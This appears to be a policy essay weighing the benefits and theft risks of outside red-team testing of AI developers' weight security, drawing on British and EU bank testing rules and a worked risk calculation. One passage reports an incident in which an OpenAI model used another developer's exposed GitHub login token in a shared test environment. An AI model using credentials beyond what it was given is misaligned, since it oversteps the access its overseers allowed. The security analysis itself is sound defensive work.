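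Tests on British banks give a rough idea of how much outsiders can do. Since 2014 British regulators have run CBEST, a scheme in which a private team attacks a financial firm's live systems, as described in the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* quotes a commentator who put the number of successful tactics at 469 across 13 of these tests, an average of about 36 per test. Some of those tactics may have exploited weaknesses the firm's own staff already knew about, so the count doesn't show how many the staff had missed.

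Outsiders can be useful even then. Managers who have dismissed a warning from staff, as they did at the infrastructure operator that CISA tested, may find a demonstration harder to dismiss. Outsiders also have less to lose by delivering bad news, if the client lets them. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* lists ways a bank might rig its own test, such as leaving out vulnerable systems, tipping off the defenders or altering the final report, with instructions for testers to report any suspicions to the regulator. An AI developer that wants to assure the public that its weights are safe has much the same temptations, and a test it commissions purely for itself is easier to rig.

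A developer could instead use its own staff, so that the findings stay in one company. EU law allows this for some financial firms, though not for the largest banks. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in-house testers must have worked for the firm or its group for at least a year, and a firm that uses them must still bring in outsiders for every third test. A similar mix seems sensible for a large AI developer. Its own team can test all year round, and an outside firm can occasionally check for problems that team no longer notices. Professional Security's commentator made a similar point about CBEST, which he called a "point in time" assessment that should add to a bank's internal testing.

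It is harder to show that outside tests prevent break-ins. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) says the scheme "continues to deliver strong assurance", but the regulators were judging their own scheme. The best argument for testing is still that the flaws exist whether or not anybody lists them.

### The case against

A list of flaws is valuable to a spy because finding them is slow and risky. Under the European Commission's rules, the first risk a bank must assess is that of giving outside testers access to sensitive information, which is defined partly as information that someone "can readily" use to attack the bank. A bank that loses such information may face fraud or a few days' disruption, but it can usually recover, whereas an AI developer can't get stolen weights back.

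A spy who has broken into the testing firm can also use the testers' access to the client's network, where they may hold working passwords and have backdoors for at least 12 weeks. Under the European Commission's rules for secret tests of banks, a control team of the few insiders who know about the test keeps the response from escalating when the bank's defenders detect the testers. The team could easily call off defenders who have in fact detected a spy using the testers' backdoor. It can prevent this by checking each alert against the testers' own log, but the rules require the testers to report their progress only once a week.

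The third objection is that several AI developers may well hire the same firm, because few firms have the skill to imitate a leading intelligence agency. A spy who broke into that firm could then get the findings on all of them. Attempts to guarantee quality can make this worse. A British bank must choose its CBEST testers from a register of approved firms, which the industry body CREST publishes on its website. The ECB wants testers to supply at least five references from earlier jobs, and unless these are anonymous, each new client learns whose findings the firm has held. Yet the ECB also recommends that a bidding firm use a code name for the client in its own paperwork, because testers may know someone on the client's defending team.

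The accidents that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 show how one tester's mistake can affect several developers. Irregular reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same faulty environment. At the AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model used a GitHub login token that another developer's model had left where anyone could find it. Nobody stole anything in either case, but a thief who got into such an environment could have reached material from more than one developer.

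A testing firm's staff can carry knowledge from one client to another without any break-in. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several AI companies may do this inadvertently. The European Central Bank wants contracts to forbid testers from using one client's information for another, but a tester who moves between AI developers will still remember how the previous one protects its model weights.

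Spreading the work among many firms wouldn't necessarily help. The ECB highly recommends hiring a different firm for every test, to get a fresh view. After five tests, five firms would have held a list of the client's weaknesses. If the client fixes half its open flaws each year, only an eighth of those in a three-year-old report remain, so the older lists would have lost much of their value. But descriptions of its staff and network layout go out of date more slowly. Small firms are also less likely than FireEye was to notice an intruder. A developer is probably better off with a large firm that keeps very little than with a series of small ones that keep everything.

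### A worked example

A short calculation shows how these arguments weigh against each other. It is only an illustration, with invented figures for how often spies succeed.

Suppose an unreported flaw would stay open for another *L* years on average. The developer repairs reported flaws at a steady pace, so half are still open after *h* years (the half-life), a quarter after 2*h* years, and so on. The average reported flaw then stays open for *m* = *h*/ln 2 years, about 1.44 times the half-life, because a few take much longer to repair. A spy finds a given flaw unaided at a rate of *q* a year and steals the report from the tester at a rate of *r* a year.

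When the rates are small, the chance that something happens is roughly its rate multiplied by the time available. Without a test, the chance that the spy learns of the flaw while it is open is therefore about *qL*. With a test, the spy has two ways to learn of it but less time, so the chance is about (*q* + *r*)*m*. Testing helps if

(*q* + *r*)*m* < *qL*, which means that *r* < *q*(*L*/*m* − 1).

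In this example, *L* is 2 years and *q* is 5 per cent a year. If the half-life is 90 days, the average reported flaw stays open for about 130 days, and testing helps as long as the yearly risk of theft is below about 23 per cent. If the half-life is one year, the average flaw stays open for more than 17 months, and the limit drops to 1.9 per cent. A developer that takes four times as long to repair flaws can therefore accept only about a twelfth of the risk of theft.

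Deletion can make up for slow repairs. If the tester destroys its copy *d* years after delivering the report, a thief has only that long to steal it. The multiplier of *r* in the calculation then changes from *m* to *m*(1 − 2^(−*d*/*h*)). With a half-life of one year and deletion after 30 days, the multiplier falls from 1.44 years to 0.08, and the limit rises from 1.9 to about 35 per cent.

| Half-life of reported flaws | How long the tester keeps its copy | Testing helps if the yearly risk of theft is below |
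|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Indefinitely | 23% |
| 6 months | Indefinitely | 8.9% |
| 1 year | Indefinitely | 1.9% |
| 1 year | 10 weeks | 16% |
| 1 year | 30 days | 35% |

The 5 per cent is a guess, but the comparison between the two risks doesn't depend on it. With a half-life of 90 days and no deletion, testing helps even if the spy is 4.6 times as likely to steal the report as to find the flaw unaided. With a half-life of one year, testing helps only if theft is less than 0.4 times as likely as unaided discovery. Once the half-life reaches about 17 months, reported flaws stay open as long as unreported ones, and testing has no benefit.

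British banks give some idea of realistic half-lives. The Bank of England expects regulators to follow a bank's repairs for six to 12 months, or longer, after a CBEST test. That period covers the whole repair plan, so half the repairs should be finished sooner. An AI developer working at a similar pace would probably fall between the 90-day and one-year rows of the table. It would need to be fairly confident in the tester's security to let the tester keep the report.

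The calculation assumes that a thief has to break in after the tester delivers the report. A spy already inside the testing firm can read each finding as the testers write it down, so deleting the report later doesn't help. If the chance of this is *p*, and later thefts are left aside, testing helps only if *p* is less than *q*(*L* − *m*). That threshold is about 8.2 per cent for a half-life of 90 days and 2.8 per cent for one year. A firm that suffered one three-month intrusion every ten years would have an intruder at some point during about 5 per cent of its 12-week tests. On these figures, only a developer that makes repairs quickly should hire the firm, though not every intruder would look for that client's findings.

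The calculation also leaves out the tester's access. A spy who takes over a backdoor during the test doesn't need to wait for the report, and may reach the weights before the developer learns of any flaws. This counts against testing, particularly if the testers could reach the weights.

The calculation also leaves out some benefits of testing. A red team shows the defenders what they failed to notice, and a defender who learns to spot stolen credentials can catch a spy who came in through a flaw the testers never found. The calculation also treats every flaw alike, whereas a developer can repair the most dangerous ones first. These benefits could easily outweigh the risk of theft at a developer whose defenders have had little practice against a skilled attacker.

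### Whether government testers would be safer

A developer worried about private firms might prefer a government team. Intelligence agencies have vetted staff, secure buildings and first-hand knowledge of how spies work. RAND wants developers facing leading intelligence agencies to use testers with experience of such agencies, and many of those testers would probably have to be current or former officials.

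But governments have lost this kind of material too. The NSA lost its attack tools, and an intruder got into the CISA system that chemical plants had used to report their weak points, though CISA found no sign that the intruder copied any. The SVR's 2020 campaign reached nine federal agencies as well as FireEye. A developer therefore shouldn't assume its findings would be safe with a government. The accidents of summer 2026 support the same conclusion, since they happened at a government institute and a private firm within days of each other. These cases can't show whether governments or private firms lose more, because governments hold more secrets and attract more attacks, while private firms can often keep a theft quiet.

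Financial regulators don't seem to consider their own files especially safe. The Bank of England has banks remove staff names, internet addresses, server names and the commands the testers typed before they send it a test report. The EU's rules let the officials overseeing a test ask for a report without sensitive information. British regulators keep the right to demand every draft, and they object to needless redaction. But they usually supervise the repairs without holding a usable plan of attack.

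A government may also want to use the flaws its testers find, as the NSA used the one behind EternalBlue. The ECB's model contract has private testers report any flaw they find in widely used software to the software's maker. But an intelligence agency that found such a flaw while testing an AI developer might prefer to keep it secret, and the developer would then keep running software the agency knew was unsafe.

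CBEST combines government oversight with private testing. The regulator chooses which of a bank's services to test, supplies some of the rules and checks the repairs, while a private firm carries out the attacks and the bank keeps the technical details. An AI developer could use a similar arrangement to get some of a government's expertise without giving the government a copy of the technical details of its weaknesses.

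### Keeping the findings on the developer's machines

Hurel and colleagues propose controls for most of the risks they identify. They assign every technical control to the developer, and every contractual one to the developer and the evaluator jointly. Their controls were designed for people who evaluate AI models, so they have to be adapted for a team that attacks a network. The rules for banks were written for that kind of team, but with a less valuable target in mind.

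One of their controls is an environment that records every session and blocks all exports. Charnock and colleagues suggest physical versions that other industries already use, such as on-site reading rooms and escorts for visitors. If the testers could read and write their findings only on the developer's machines, a thief who broke into the testing firm would find no report to steal. CISA's team, by contrast, ran its exercise from rented servers that stored all the data.

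A red team can't do all its work this way without spoiling the test. A real spy attacks from outside, so the testers need their own servers to send phishing emails and control their backdoors. They may also not want to put their best tools on a machine the client can inspect. And if the defenders notice the visiting testers, they will be more alert than usual, which is why the European Commission wants tests kept secret from them.

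A reasonable compromise is to let the testers attack from their own machines but write up the results on the developer's. The testers' servers would still hold passwords and captured files during the test, but never the full report. The developer should keep that report on a separate network, since the testers may have just shown that an intruder can read anything on the main one. Microsoft did much the same with its bug database after the 2013 theft.

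A ban on taking copies away makes it harder for testers to improve, because they learn by comparing one job with another, and a firm that keeps nothing has to rely on its staff's memories. Its senior people would also have to visit the developer to check a report before it was final. The ECB suggests that clients ask whether a firm's quality checks on each test have been independently reviewed, and a strict ban makes such checks slower and more expensive. These drawbacks may outweigh the benefits for a bank, but the ban is probably worthwhile for a developer whose weights are worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

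### Splitting the team

A spy who takes over one tester's laptop gets whatever that tester can see, so splitting the work limits what a spy can learn. For example, one group could test how an outsider gets into the network, and another could start from inside and test whether an intruder can reach the model weights. Neither group's notes would then describe the whole route. Charnock and colleagues recommend dividing duties and giving each person only the information their job requires.

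The rules for banks already separate the people who gather intelligence on the client from those who carry out the attack, even when both work for the same company. The main purpose is to keep the intelligence unbiased. The intelligence team still passes its report to the attackers, so the separation does little to stop a thief who gets into the attackers' files.

Splitting the attackers into separate teams reduces the quality of the testing more than any other safeguard here, because a red team's main purpose is to find how small weaknesses combine. CISA's testers got from a forgotten web shell to the whole Windows network because the same people saw the keys on the shared drive and understood what those keys opened. Two teams that couldn't compare notes might each report a minor problem and miss how an attacker could use both together. Someone on the developer's staff could combine the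 reports afterwards, but would have to guess at combinations that nobody had tried.

It therefore makes sense to use the split only around the systems that hold the weights. One team could try to reach the edge of those systems, and a second team could then start from there. There is precedent for starting partway along a route, since the rules for banks already allow a stuck team a "leg-up". The second team's test would be less realistic, but the first team could still test most of the network in the usual way.

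### Access that expires

Automatic expiry guards against forgotten access, such as the web shell that CISA's team found. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire on a set date, a checklist for ending each job, and a search for dormant accounts. The EU's rules add "kill switches", which disable the testers' malicious software after an agreed date or outside the agreed systems. Testers must also shut down the servers that control their backdoors.

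Expiry does little harm if the developer sets a generous date. Otherwise, the testers may run out of time while they are still making progress, and the developer may wrongly conclude that its defences held. Charnock and colleagues describe this problem in model evaluations, where evaluators with too little time can miss dangerous abilities. Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, for instance, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 12-week minimum for bank tests is a better guide for a network red team, and the Bank of England advises considering an extension if the testers haven't finished the agreed scenarios.

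The testers' access to the developer's systems also needs an expiry date. Kill switches disable the testers' own tools, but a password they captured keeps working until someone changes it. The European Commission has testers tell the client securely which accounts they compromised so that the client can change the passwords. These measures don't stop a spy who takes over the access while it is still valid, so the developer could also limit the testers' connections to known addresses and agreed hours. This would make the test less realistic, because real spies don't keep to such limits and a defender who noticed the pattern could identify the testers.

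### Deleting the tester's copy

If the testers do keep a copy, deleting it limits how long a thief has to steal it. The rules for banks require deletion at the end of a test, but the EU's rules set no deadline in days, and the ECB leaves the client and the testers to agree on the details.

A 30-day deadline would clash with the rest of the process. Under the EU's rules, the testers have up to four weeks after the attack to deliver their report and up to ten weeks to replay the attack step by step with the defenders, which would be hard if they had deleted their notes. If they reported at once and the replay took place at the end of the ten weeks, they would need their copy for all ten. In the example with a half-life of one year, that would reduce the acceptable risk of theft from 35 to about 16 per cent a year. The developer could avoid the conflict by holding the replay within a month,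 or by keeping the only copy itself and lending it to the testers for the day of the replay.

Deleting records also makes later work harder. Testers who return after a year to check the repairs have to relearn the network, and a firm accused of damaging a client's systems may need its logs to defend itself. The ECB expects clients to ask how long a firm keeps such records. The developer could hold the logs for both sides, sealed if the testers don't trust the developer.

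No client can be sure that a firm has deleted everything, since copies may survive in backups, chat and email, which the SVR searched at FireEye. The ECB's model contract gives the client the right to an audit, which would be worth using here. Deletion is easier to check if the contract required the firm to keep its files in one place from the start.

### Fixing faster

Quick repairs protect the developer wherever the thief got the information, including from the developer's own network. They also help against a spy who never steals anything. In the worked example, cutting the half-life from a year to 90 days raises the acceptable risk of theft to 23 per cent a year. If repairs stay slow and the tester instead deletes its copy after ten weeks, the acceptable risk is 16 per cent.

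The rules for banks allow more than four months after an attack ends to produce a plan for repairs, not counting the authority's own review. The defenders have up to ten weeks to write their own report. Once the authority has confirmed that both reports are complete, the bank has another eight weeks to submit the plan. A bank can start repairs sooner, and an AI developer should do so.

A repair needn't wait for the test to end either. If the people gathering intelligence for a CBEST test discover a major weakness, they must tell the client immediately, and the client may fix it. The testers can then pretend the weakness is still there and continue from the point it would have taken them to. This preserves most of the test, although the defenders may guess from an urgent, unexplained repair that something is going on.

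The developer can also block an attack route without repairing every flaw along it. CISA's team needed the keys on the shared drive to go further, so removing them would have blocked that route even while the web server was still out of date. A report that describes the whole route helps the developer choose the step it can block fastest. But a thief with the same report may find a way around that fix, and a hurried repair can leave the underlying problem in place. The European Commission requires banks to analyse the root cause of every finding, which takes longer but stops the same mistake from reappearing elsewhere.

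### A duty to report breaches

A developer that knows someone has stolen its findings can drop other work and fix the flaws. The ECB's model contract requires testers to report security incidents connected with the work immediately, and Hurel and colleagues recommend a similar clause for evaluators. Because a firm can take weeks to work out what a thief has copied, the clause should require it to warn the client as soon as it suspects an intruder, even if it doesn't yet know whether the intruder opened that client's files.

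Such a clause is useless if the firm never notices the intruder, and even FireEye took months to notice the SVR. Hurel and colleagues want developers to assess an evaluator's security before giving it access. The ECB goes further and wants testers to log and monitor every access to information about the test. After a theft, good logs also let the firm tell each client whether the intruder opened its report, just as Mozilla could tell which flaw reports an intruder had opened in Bugzilla.

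Some early warnings will be false alarms. Even so, if a developer hears during a test that the testing firm may have an intruder, it should usually suspend the test, cancel the testers' access and treat any unexplained login as hostile. Until it knows whether the alarm is real, it can't tell whether the person using the testers' backdoor is a tester or a spy. If the alarm turns out to be false, the developer will have lost some weeks of testing and told its defenders that a test was under way.
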